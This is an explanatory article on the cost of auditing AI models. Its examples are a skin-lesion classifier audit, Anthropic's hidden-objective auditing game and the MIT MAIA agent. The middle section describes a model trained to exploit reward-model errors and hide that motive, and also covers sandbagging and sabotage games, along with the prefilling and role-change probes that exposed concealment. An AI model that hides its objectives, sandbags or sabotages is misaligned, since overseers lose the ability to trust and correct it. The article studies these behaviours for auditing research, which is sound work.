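# The cost of expert model audits and what automation has done to it

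## What an explanatory audit involves and where its cost arises

An explanatory audit is an investigation of why an AI model behaves as it does, including when it fails and what its answers depend on, with evidence to support the conclusions. A benchmark, the more common way to assess a model, scores it on a fixed set of test items. If a model that reads photographs of skin gets 70% of a benchmark right, a buyer learns roughly how good the model is, but not which patients it will fail. An explanatory audit might establish that the errors cluster in photographs taken under warm light, and that changing the light alone changes the model's answer. A clinic can then change its lamps or turn the product down.

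An explanatory audit examines the behaviour of one model, the target model, and produces an explanation that someone else can test. The word "audit" usually covers more than this. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses it for any systematic check of an AI system against claims, expectations or standards, by methods that range from code review to ethnography. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside verification of what leading AI companies claim about safety and security, which includes examining their governance and their internal use of models.

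Even plain measurement is difficult with benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability such as reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly as height can. Benchmarks use test items as a proxy for it, and the proxy is sometimes poor. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

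Better scores can partly explain why a model fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by the abilities they demand and models by the abilities they have. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. This works for causes already on the list of scales, but an audit also has to catch causes that nobody listed, such as the colour of the light.

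### Who wants an audit, and what they can see

The provider is the company that trains a model or offers it to others. It wants to find faults early and trace them to something its engineers can repair. A model user is a person or organisation that relies on a model someone else trained, such as a hospital or a software firm. Model users usually cannot repair the model, and want to know whether to trust it on their own cases. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who studies skin-cancer apps, said that consumers "really don't know what they're getting". Regulators, insurers and investors mostly want to know whether a provider's claims are accurate.

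Providers and model users also differ in what they can examine. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine or change the model's internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the results of internal tests. A provider has all of this, but a hospital that buys a finished product normally has only black-box access and the information in the sales documents.

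Researchers disagree about how much that matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and notes that it has the strength of showing the auditor what the system actually outputs. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the space of possible inputs is far too large to search, so the auditor must guess which inputs are worth trying, and those guesses shape the conclusion. A model can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning. Both points apply to an explanatory audit, where changing an input and watching the output is a sound way to test a suspicion but doesn't help much in forming one.

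### The stages, followed through one audit

In an explanatory audit, the auditor formalises the question, forms hypotheses, designs data that vary one factor at a time, runs the tests, and checks the answer against rival explanations. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the understanding people gain this way as "slow and expensive to obtain".

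One expert-led audit is unusually well documented. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined five programs that classify pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Two came from public smartphone apps, and the other three came from academic work or competitions. The study is now dated, since one classifier is from 2018 and another imitates the winner of a 2020 contest. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives the details.

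The team first benchmarked the five classifiers on 282 pictures from Stanford clinics, none of which the classifiers could have seen in training. None performed satisfactorily. The pictures included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases than usual, and may have differed in other ways, so the team could not tell from the scores which differences were responsible.

Formalising the question means turning a general worry, such as whether an app can be trusted, into a question that a test can answer. The team asked which visible attributes push a classifier's output from benign to malignant, and restricted the question to melanomas and the harmless lesions that resemble them. Four of the classifiers predicted melanoma specifically and one predicted malignancy in general, so the team also had to judge whether a comparison was fair. It then filtered two image collections to match the question,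 one of 20,260 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin) and one of 889 ordinary clinical photographs. This stage requires enough knowledge of the field to judge which questions matter and enough knowledge of measurement to judge which of them can be answered. One person seldom has both, so the time goes into getting specialists to agree on the question.

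A hypothesis names a factor that might drive the output. Experience with earlier failures helps people come up with one. DeGrave recounts a pneumonia model that picked up which hospital an X-ray came from by reading the markers on the film, and models for collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A programmer would be unlikely to think of the drains. A physician might, but would need to know that models rely on such things. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues wrote in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the preprint of the study, that explaining even one prediction takes high levels of both AI knowledge and dermatology. The list of possible factors has no natural end, so people stop when they run out of ideas or money.

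Next, the auditor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the factor being tested. For text, these can be fairly quick to make. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from ten existing test sets in small ways that usually changed the right answer. One item says that two chow dogs of similar colour stand face to face in a picture, and changing "two" to "three" makes this true sentence false. For many of the test sets, writing some 1,000 items took about a person-week. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals.

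Gardner and colleagues advised against giving this job to crowd workers, who would struggle to understand what each test was for. They also saw little hope of automating the harder edits, because a program that could make them would usually have to be able to do the task already. That objection is much weaker now that models have improved, which is the main reason to expect savings at this stage.

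Skin lesions are harder to edit than sentences, so DeGrave's team trained image generators to do it. Given a photograph, a generator produced two altered versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. An altered image of this sort is a counterfactual: a realistic variant of an input that gets a different output. In training, each generator minimised a weighted sum of three penalties,

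L = λ₁L(realism) + λ₂L(target) + λ₃L(reconstruction).

The realism penalty grew when another network could tell the image from a real photograph. The target penalty grew when the classifier's output missed the target score, which was 0.05 (benign) or 0.95 (malignant) for the final pairs. The reconstruction penalty kept the altered image close enough to the original for the generator to turn it back. The team set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and lowered λ₃ from a published value of 100 to 3, checking the images by eye until the differences were visible. It also had to fix a flaw in the published method, which could alter attributes that were only correlated with the ones the classifier used, and an auditor who missed this would have attributed the classifier's output to the wrong attributes.

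Much of the work of running the tests was engineering by the team, who unpacked the two apps' Android files to reach the networks inside, rebuilt them in common software, and compared the copies with the originals on 1,000 images. The developers of some other prominent systems declined to hand over their models, so those systems were not audited. The tests also needed ten generators, one for each pairing of five classifiers with two image collections, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

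Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then reviewed the images, first removing those with visible defects. That left 192 source photographs, each with one pair of counterfactuals for each of the five classifiers, or 960 pairs in total. The dermatologists worked independently and did not know which image in a pair the classifier had rated malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded what differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team sorted those descriptions into a menu for the rest. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes. At that pace, 960 pairs take 24 hours per dermatologist, or 48 hours for the two, not counting the time for screening images, sorting descriptions or programming.

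### What the dermatologists found, and what stayed open

All five classifiers responded to features a dermatologist would look at. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it nearly always went with a malignant rating. The exception was ModelDerm, the 2018 classifier, on dermoscopic images, which it had never seen in training.

The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' ratings. Brown spots there made some classifiers more likely to rate the lesion malignant and others more likely to rate it benign. Hair was usually associated with benign ratings in dermoscopic images but could be associated with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggested to Stanford HAI that one classifier's training set might have held many melanomas on hairy skin, but checking that explanation would require the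 training data.

Validation means checking whether something other than the suspected factor could have produced the result. Someone has to think of each rival explanation and design an experiment to test it against the suspected one, and each rival can require new data and tests. The team had no reliable way to change most attributes without changing others. Colour was an exception, because a formula can shift only the tint of an image. When the team shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, rated pinker images as more benign, and the app Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes implied. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finding about hair has no such controlled experiment behind it and relies on the generators and the judgement of two dermatologists.

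A more troubling result was that, in clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most frequent difference overall and consistently went with malignant ratings. This could be explained by darker skin, dimmer light or a camera setting. The team tried to separate these explanations by changing the brightness of the images in three ways, but the conclusions varied with the method. This was probably the most important question for a patient with dark skin, and it remained unanswered after an audit that took two specialists and months of computing.

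The method may also have missed some faults. Generators of this type struggle with large changes of shape, so a classifier's dependence on the size of a lesion might have gone undetected. The two dermatologists generally agreed on which attributes mattered and in which direction, but not on how often they appeared. Gardner and colleagues make a related point about their edited test items, which can reveal a model's faults but cannot prove that it is sound.

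Nobody had correct answers to check the audits of the five classifiers against, as is normal in a real audit. To measure how good an audit method is, researchers therefore train a flaw, called a planted behaviour, into a model on purpose. In a language model, the planted behaviour can be as elaborate as a hidden objective. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can calculate a solve rate, the share of audits that correctly identify the planted behaviour.

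Audits that sift many items need two further measures. Recall is the share of real problems the auditor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The items are often transcripts, full records of what a model was told, wrote and did in one run. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real problem, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8 of the 10 and about 50 of the 990 harmless transcripts. Someone then has to read about 58 transcripts to find 8 problems. The auditor in these audits is often a judge model, an AI model that grades transcripts or explanations in place of a person.

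### A simple cost model

A formula shows where the money goes:

C = w(q + n(d + v)) + nr

Here C is the cost of an audit, w is the hourly wage, q is the number of hours spent formalising the question, and n is the number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis takes d hours of data design and v hours of validation, and costs r in computing. The formula simplifies real work. In the dermatology audit, the hours spent looking at counterfactuals were used for both producing and testing hypotheses, and none of the terms covers the cost of gaining access to the models.

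Automation in this field mostly means having an auditing agent do some of the work that takes up those hours. An agent is an AI model that uses a set of tools to pursue a goal, planning and carrying out many steps by itself. A tool is a program that the agent can call, for example to edit an image or query the target model. If the agent designs the data, d falls towards zero and r rises. The numbers below are invented and based on a wage of $150 an hour, 8 hours spent on the question and 6 hypotheses.

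| Invented scenario | Human hours | Computing | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All by hand (d = 12, v = 6) | 8 + 6 × 18 = 116 | negligible | $17,400 |
| Agent designs the data (d = 0, v = 6, r = $20) | 8 + 6 × 6 = 44 | $120 | $6,720 |
| Validation also falls to 2 hours (d = 0, v = 2, r = $20) | 8 + 6 × 2 = 20 | $120 | $3,120 |

Data design takes 72 of the 116 hours in the manual audit, and removing all of it cuts the cost by a factor of about 2.6, to $6,720. Computing makes up less than 2% of that, so making it cheaper would hardly help. Most of the rest is wages for people who check answers. Cutting validation from 6 hours to 2 would save another $3,600, but even if validation took no time, the 8 hours spent on the question would still cost $1,200.

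An agent also tends to raise n, the number of hypotheses, because it can produce them at almost no cost, but a person still has to validate each one. At 2 hours of validation and $20 of computing, each additional hypothesis adds $320. An agent that returned 50 hypotheses instead of 6 would bring the total to $17,200, almost the price of the audit by hand. The audit may also have to be paid for again. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and a model user may not hear that a provider has changed the model.

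So far the comparison assumes that both audits work equally well. Suppose instead that an audit by hand finds the fault 80% of the time and the cheapest automated one 40% of the time (invented figures again). Dividing each audit's cost by its chance of success gives $17,400 / 0.8 = $21,750 per successful audit by hand and $3,120 / 0.4 = $7,800 per successful automated audit. The automated audit is still cheaper, but by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.6.

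That division makes the automated audit look better than it is, because it counts a failed audit only as a wasted fee, as if the client would notice the failure and order another audit. Without an answer key, the client may well conclude that the model has no fault and put it to use. Suppose a missed fault then does harm worth H dollars. If the model does have a fault, the expected cost of one audit by hand is $17,400 + 0.2H, and that of one automated audit is $3,120 + 0.6H. The two are equal when H is $35,700. The audit by hand is cheaper when H is higher, and one missed melanoma could easily cost more than that.

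## Four expert teams search for a hidden objective

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planted a flaw in one of its own models and asked four teams of researchers to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reports the result of this "blind auditing game", in which the four blue teams did not know how the red team had trained the model.

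The red team planted an objective, which is harder to identify than a single bad behavior because one objective can produce dozens of behaviors that seem unrelated.

### How the red team built the model

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate answers, a second AI model called the reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by flattering users.

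The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette. In others, the models favour answers that recommend a film, urge the reader to vote or give a country's population in brackets.

The target model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. The red team first trained it on many synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the 52 mistakes as known facts. In the forum discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks explained that this stage alone did not make the model exploit the mistakes. The red team also had to reward the model for exploiting them, and did so for 47 of the 52.

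A model with only this training would readily state that it was after high scores, and the audit would have been very short. So the red team also trained it to hide the reason for its behaviour. One of the invented mistakes in the documents was that reward models gave very low scores to any answer that admitted such flaws, so hiding them helped the model pursue high scores, just as adding chocolate did.

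The red team then had to show that it had planted one objective and not 47 separate habits. Its main evidence was that the model also exploited 5 mistakes it had not been rewarded for exploiting. All these shared with the other 47 was a high score from reward models. The model also exploited new reward-model mistakes that the red team described in the prompt. A model that followed any suggestion in its prompt would pass this second test too, so the test needed a control. According to one reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model followed the new preferences of reward models more than similar preferences unrelated to reward models.

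This kind of generalisation isn't automatic. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flaw in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The model exploited mistakes they had left out of the training when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only on high-scoring answers. Without a check for this generalisation, the blue teams might have searched for an objective that the model didn't have.

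### The contest

Each team began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then gave the team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of all the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reported that three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API, as a paying customer would. According to the reader's notes, only the first two teams could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features a person can name.

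| Team | Queries to the model | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic's public summary of the game does not include team sizes or a time limit. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spent "a few days" on such audits. The only precise figure is from the best-performing team, where one researcher found the decisive training data in 90 minutes.

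That data was decisive for all three winning teams. Documents about reward-model mistakes made up a very small part of the sample, but once a team found them, it could read the list of mistakes directly or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The model's secrecy training evidently did more to keep it from revealing its motives than its general knowledge.

### How the teams searched

The easiest way to start was to chat with the model and write down anything odd, and auditors found many examples. In one, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, answered vaguely that it added depth of flavour. Auditors also asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.

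Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, produced better clues. Auditors began the answer as a page of private notes that broke off at "I should remember not to mention", and the model sometimes went on to name reward models. Because a language model continues whatever text comes before, an opening it would not have written itself can lead to answers that its training in secrecy didn't cover.

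In a follow-up study, when they already knew the hidden objective, the researchers also took the model out of its assistant role by having it write the user's side of a conversation or narrate the assistant's behaviour in the third person. According to figures that Sheshadri and colleagues quote from the original paper, the model revealed information about reward-model mistakes in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who draws 100 samples has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one disclosure (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), but still has to recognise it among a lot of strange text.

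Neither method needs weights or training data, so team 4 could in principle have won with them if its API accepted text outside the usual chat format. One forum commenter who had applied unsuccessfully to join team 4 doubted that its members were as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. But the leaks may be largely due to how the red team built the model. Marks noted in the same discussion that 2.4% of samples revealed something about the mistakes even with an empty prompt, and that this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training. In the Llama replication, both role-changing methods worked until Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to conceal its objective, which cut disclosures to nearly zero.

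The teams with training data could search it. A keyword search finds exact words, which is enough once somebody suspects reward models. A semantic search finds passages on a similar topic, whatever their wording. A program turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, which represent their meaning, and ranks the documents by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The auditor reads the documents at the top of the ranking.

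The best-performing team took a more elaborate route, through a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at any moment. In the standard version, an encoder computes the features f = ReLU(Wx + b) from the activations x, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

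‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term grows when the features lose information about x. The second grows when many features are active at once, and penalizing this tends to make each feature specific enough to interpret. The features have no names at first, so somebody has to read the passages on which each feature is most active and work out what they have in common.

The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. It then read the training passages that most strongly activated each feature, until it found a feature that responded to text about the biases of reward models. The passages that activated this feature came from the synthetic documents.

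Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished by this, because the team seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Then they tried a semantic search with the same sentence, and it found the documents equally well without looking inside the model. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, which was enough to match them.

The autoencoder did have an advantage over semantic search for an auditor who starts from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. The features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model biases as well as some about cooking, whereas a semantic search for the recipe returns other recipes. The researchers could also switch the bias features on and off to show that these features caused the model to add chocolate. DeGrave's team had needed months of computing to make comparable changes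 to its pictures of skin lesions.

However, someone has to train the autoencoder first. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on the target model's activations and on the synthetic documents, which an outside auditor normally could not do. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a ready-made autoencoder for Llama on their replica and found a feature that activated wherever the model exploited a mistake. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

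### What the search cost

The shortest reported search took 1.5 person-hours, or $225 at a wage of $150 an hour. This excludes the time spent compiling the list and writing up the explanation, and any work by the rest of the team. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, each team member spent up to 24 hours. Assuming three people per team, that is up to 72 person-hours per team and 288 across all four teams.

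A later game with published hours suggests that the assumption gives the right order of magnitude. Taylor and Bloom's *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* (2025) describes a search for models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on five models and then a further 80, according to the paper's Alignment Forum version. That makes 48 person-hours per model, or $7,200 at the same wage. A reasonable guess for the hidden-objective game is between a few dozen and two hundred person-hours per team.

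Building the target model took far longer. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimated that it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, which he thought would surprise most people. At 160 hours a month, that is 1,280 to 1,920 person-hours, or $192,000 to $288,000. About 30% of the time probably went into implementing and testing the method of training on synthetic documents, which doesn't need to be repeated. Marks guessed that he could make another model of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. Even 1.5 months is 240 person-hours, as much as the sandbagging team spent on its whole audit.

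A company that audits a real model does not have to plant a flaw in it. Building a flawed model is a cost of testing the auditors and their tools, and a company can spread that cost over many audits if it reuses the model. It can do the same with the cost of the autoencoder and the software for searching training data. The estimate also excludes the labour of building those two tools, the computing, and the red team's time for grading. The blue teams saved time deciding what to investigate, because the organisers gave each of them a behaviour to explain.

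What remained was mostly the search for an idea. Marks writes that almost all the work in this kind of audit goes into forming the hypothesis, and that testing it is relatively easy afterwards. The simple cost formula has no term for that search. With s hours for it, the formula becomes

C = w(q + s + n(d + v)) + nr,

and in this game s was probably the largest term by far. An agent that only designed test data would have saved these teams very little. They would have gained more from one that could read through thousands of documents or features and notice the one that mattered.

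### What a planted objective can prove

The count of wins and losses is only weak evidence that auditors need training data. If access to the data made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was team 4. Team 4 also lacked the weights, and its members may have differed in skill from the other teams. All three successful teams relied on the documents, which is better evidence. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and points out that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

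This is discouraging for model users, who normally have only the access team 4 had and seldom employ anyone with these teams' skills.

The blue teams also knew that there was something to find. They all investigated the same flawed model and had no harmless one to compare it with, so the game could not measure a false-positive rate. Taylor and Bloom included harmless models, and after 160 person-hours their blue team had classified only one of five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models, giving each a probability of sandbagging above 90%. It also missed one of the two real sandbaggers, giving it a probability of 25% and calling it "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, when the team could also train the models, it cleared one of the harmless ones, which brought its total to two correct classifications out of five.

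Taylor and Bloom think their sandbagging models may have been unrealistically hard to detect, because the red team could train them to underperform directly, without the models having to reason about it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an easier game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They mixed two harmless models with three that sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it, and a researcher working with an auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. An auditor's success rate in such games depends heavily on how the red team creates the flaw, and a client with a real model doesn't know which game the model resembles.

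Marks sees the hidden-objective model as realistic in some respects. Its objective resembles a known problem with reward models, and part of its bad behaviour arose by generalisation, as it might in ordinary training. But he also notes that so much unusual training left it less coherent than a normal model and sometimes confused about what a reward model is. Its most serious defect as a test is that its training documents more or less state the answer, so an auditor who finds one immediately understands most of it. A data search would find much less if the flaw had emerged during reinforcement learning and no document described it.

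He warns that if researchers validate their methods only on planted flaws, they could end up with methods that work on nothing else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a related worry. Current models are bad at keeping secrets consistently, so simply probing their behaviour works well in these tests, but he doesn't expect it to work on the models that concern him most. Marks suggests testing auditors on models that companies have already released and whose faults are now known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. Those flaws would be natural, but auditors could be scored only against the ones somebody had already noticed.

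More games would help separate a team's skill from the value of its tools, but people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also too scarce for a large sample. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, since an agent can restart from the same point as often as the researchers like.

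## An agent that experiments on image models

About a year before Anthropic published the hidden-objective game, researchers at MIT built MAIA, an agent that could run experiments on image models by itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* introduced it in April 2024. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images as well as text. Models have improved so much since then that MAIA's scores are out of date, but later agents still work in much the same way. The MIT team was also among the first to measure how much of an expert's work such an agent could do.

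MAIA mostly studied single neurons. A neuron, or unit, is a small component of a network that computes one number, its activation, for each image. If a dog classifier relies on a neuron that responds to snow, it may fail to recognize a dog on a beach. Neurons are unlabeled, like the autoencoder features in the hidden-objective game, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

Researchers had been automating this naming since 2017, starting with Network Dissection. That program compared the parts of an image that activated a neuron with objects that people had outlined and labelled by hand, so it could not find concepts missing from the labels. MILAN (2022), a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons, could answer in free text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) traces this work through to Describe-and-Dissect, the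 method introduced in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). Describe-and-Dissect uses ready-made models to caption the images that activate a neuron most strongly and then combine the captions.

These programs worked in a single pass, starting from the images that activated a neuron most. Such images usually have several features in common. If they all show men in suits, the neuron might respond to ties, collars, chins or indoor light, and looking at the same images for longer won't show which. To find out, somebody has to change one of these features and measure the activation again.

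### How MAIA investigated a neuron

MAIA received a question in ordinary language and a manual for two sets of Python functions. The first set returned a neuron's activation for any image and highlighted the region responsible. The second set found, made and described images. MAIA wrote a short program that combined these functions, then used the program's results to decide what to try next.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes one investigation in which a user asks what a particular neuron detects. MAIA first fetches the 15 images that activate the neuron most from ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. They show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks, so MAIA hypothesizes that the neuron detects facial expressions, chins or neckties.

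MAIA then tests each explanation separately. It can write a prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, or send an instruction to a program that edits images. Here it adds a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rises. The face already had a chin before the edit, so the result favours neckties over chins as the explanation. DeGrave's team had to train ten image generators to get comparable pairs of skin lesion images, whereas MAIA could produce its pairs by giving existing programs a line of text.

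An agent that has just proposed that a neuron responds to neckties may be biased towards seeing neckties in its results. MAIA could therefore send images to a fresh instance of GPT-4V that had not been given its hypotheses, and ask it to describe the highlighted regions or summarise what several images had in common. MAIA then revised its hypotheses and wrote the next program. Once it was confident, it gave a description of the neuron and a short label.

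### Comparison with eight experts

The team had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three target models: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, which learned to match images with text. MILAN described the same neurons. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of them with MAIA's tools and instructions, one researcher per neuron. They typically needed 7 rounds of experiments, and up to 39 for the hardest neurons.

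Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, and even an expert's can be wrong, so the team scored all descriptions by how well they predicted activations on new images. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For the description "intricate masks", one matching prompt asked for a Venetian mask and one unrelated prompt for a red bus. Each neuron had three descriptions. From the resulting 42 prompts, another instance of GPT-4 chose the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least, and the team measured the neuron's activation on the images generated from them. A better description should produce a larger difference in activation between the two groups.

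| Target model | MILAN: matching / unrelated (gap) | MAIA: matching / unrelated (gap) | Experts: matching / unrelated (gap) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 (1.57) | 3.50 / 1.33 (2.17) | 4.15 / 1.34 (2.81) |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 (1.35) | 1.93 / −0.22 (2.15) | 2.75 / −0.55 (3.30) |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 (1.05) | 3.41 / 1.75 (1.66) | 3.29 / 1.89 (1.40) |

The DINO figures for MAIA and the experts are averages recomputed from the paper's per-layer results. The paper's own averages (1.93 and 0.54 for MAIA, 1.97 and −0.23 for the experts) don't match those results.

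MAIA beat MILAN on all three models. The team described it as often on par with the experts, which is fair for CLIP but generous for the other two, where MAIA made up a little under half of the difference between MILAN and the experts. The comparison with the experts is rough because they described only a quarter of the neurons. MAIA's lead over MILAN came mainly from the later layers, which tend to respond to whole objects and scenes. In the last block of ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN's. In the first layer, the two were almost equal.

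For a second test, the team built 85 synthetic neurons that responded to known concepts. Each was a program that detected concepts in an image and returned a confidence score as its activation. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responded to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash.

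Crowd workers saw the true label with two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time, and preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time. The experts had described only about 21 of these neurons, with ten judges per comparison, so 53% is probably too close to an even split to show that MAIA did better. These percentages also don't measure how often the descriptions were correct, since a judge can prefer the less wrong of two wrong descriptions. The neurons were also fairly easy to describe, since the team could not build synthetic versions of neurons that detect edges, for example, or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres.

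### Two trial audits

Describing neurons is only a step towards an explanatory audit, so the team also gave MAIA two tasks closer to one. In the first, the target model was a small classifier of four dog breeds. In its training images, each breed nearly always appeared against a certain background, such as snow or jungle, and the test images changed these pairings. A classifier that had learned to recognise snow instead of a corgi would therefore make mistakes on the test images. The original classifier got 73.1% of them right.

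The classifier's final layer had 512 neurons. The team picked the 50 most informative with a regression that penalizes the sum of its weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. MAIA experimented on each of the 50, often by generating images of all four breeds in different surroundings, and classified the neuron as selective for one breed or as spurious. It kept 22. The team then trained a new final step on those 22, still using images with the misleading backgrounds.

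| Neurons used | Images for the final step | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 (original classifier) | Misleading backgrounds | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by regression | Misleading backgrounds | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, at random | Misleading backgrounds | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by regression | Misleading backgrounds | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Misleading backgrounds | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by regression | 320 with balanced backgrounds | 86.5% |

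Using only the 22 neurons MAIA selected removed about 39% of the original classifier's errors. The other selections of 22 neurons did much worse on the same images, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer neurons. This is the best evidence that MAIA's explanations were useful, because acting on them improved the classifier.

However, the last row shows that plain regression did better still with 320 images in which breeds and backgrounds were properly mixed. Someone who already suspects the background and can collect such images doesn't need the agent. MAIA is more useful to someone who can't collect them, although it had help here as well. Its instructions listed the four breeds and the five kinds of background, defined "selective" and "spurious", and included a rule to choose "spurious" when in doubt, but didn't reveal which breed went with which background. The classifier's training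 images also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA made its test images with version 1.5. The test images were therefore probably much closer to the training images than a generated skin lesion would be to a clinic's photograph.

In the second task, MAIA looked for images that ResNet-152 was likely to misclassify. It received the probability that the classifier assigned to one class and searched for settings in which this probability fell even though the object was still in the image. MAIA found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black Labrador retrievers. For some other classes, such as flagpoles, it found no weakness.

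The team called this experiment exploratory and reported examples without a success rate, so MAIA's recall and false-positive rate as an auditor of whole classifiers are unknown. The task is still interesting for model users because it requires only images and class probabilities. A hospital could run it on a black-box product that displayed its probabilities.

### What people still had to do

MAIA formed the hypotheses, designed the data, ran the tests and did some of the validation. People chose the target model, turned the concern into a question, decided which neurons to examine, wrote the instructions and tools, and had to check the conclusions. In the cost formula, MAIA reduces the search s and the data design d, but q remains, and v shrinks only to the extent that MAIA's conclusions can be trusted.

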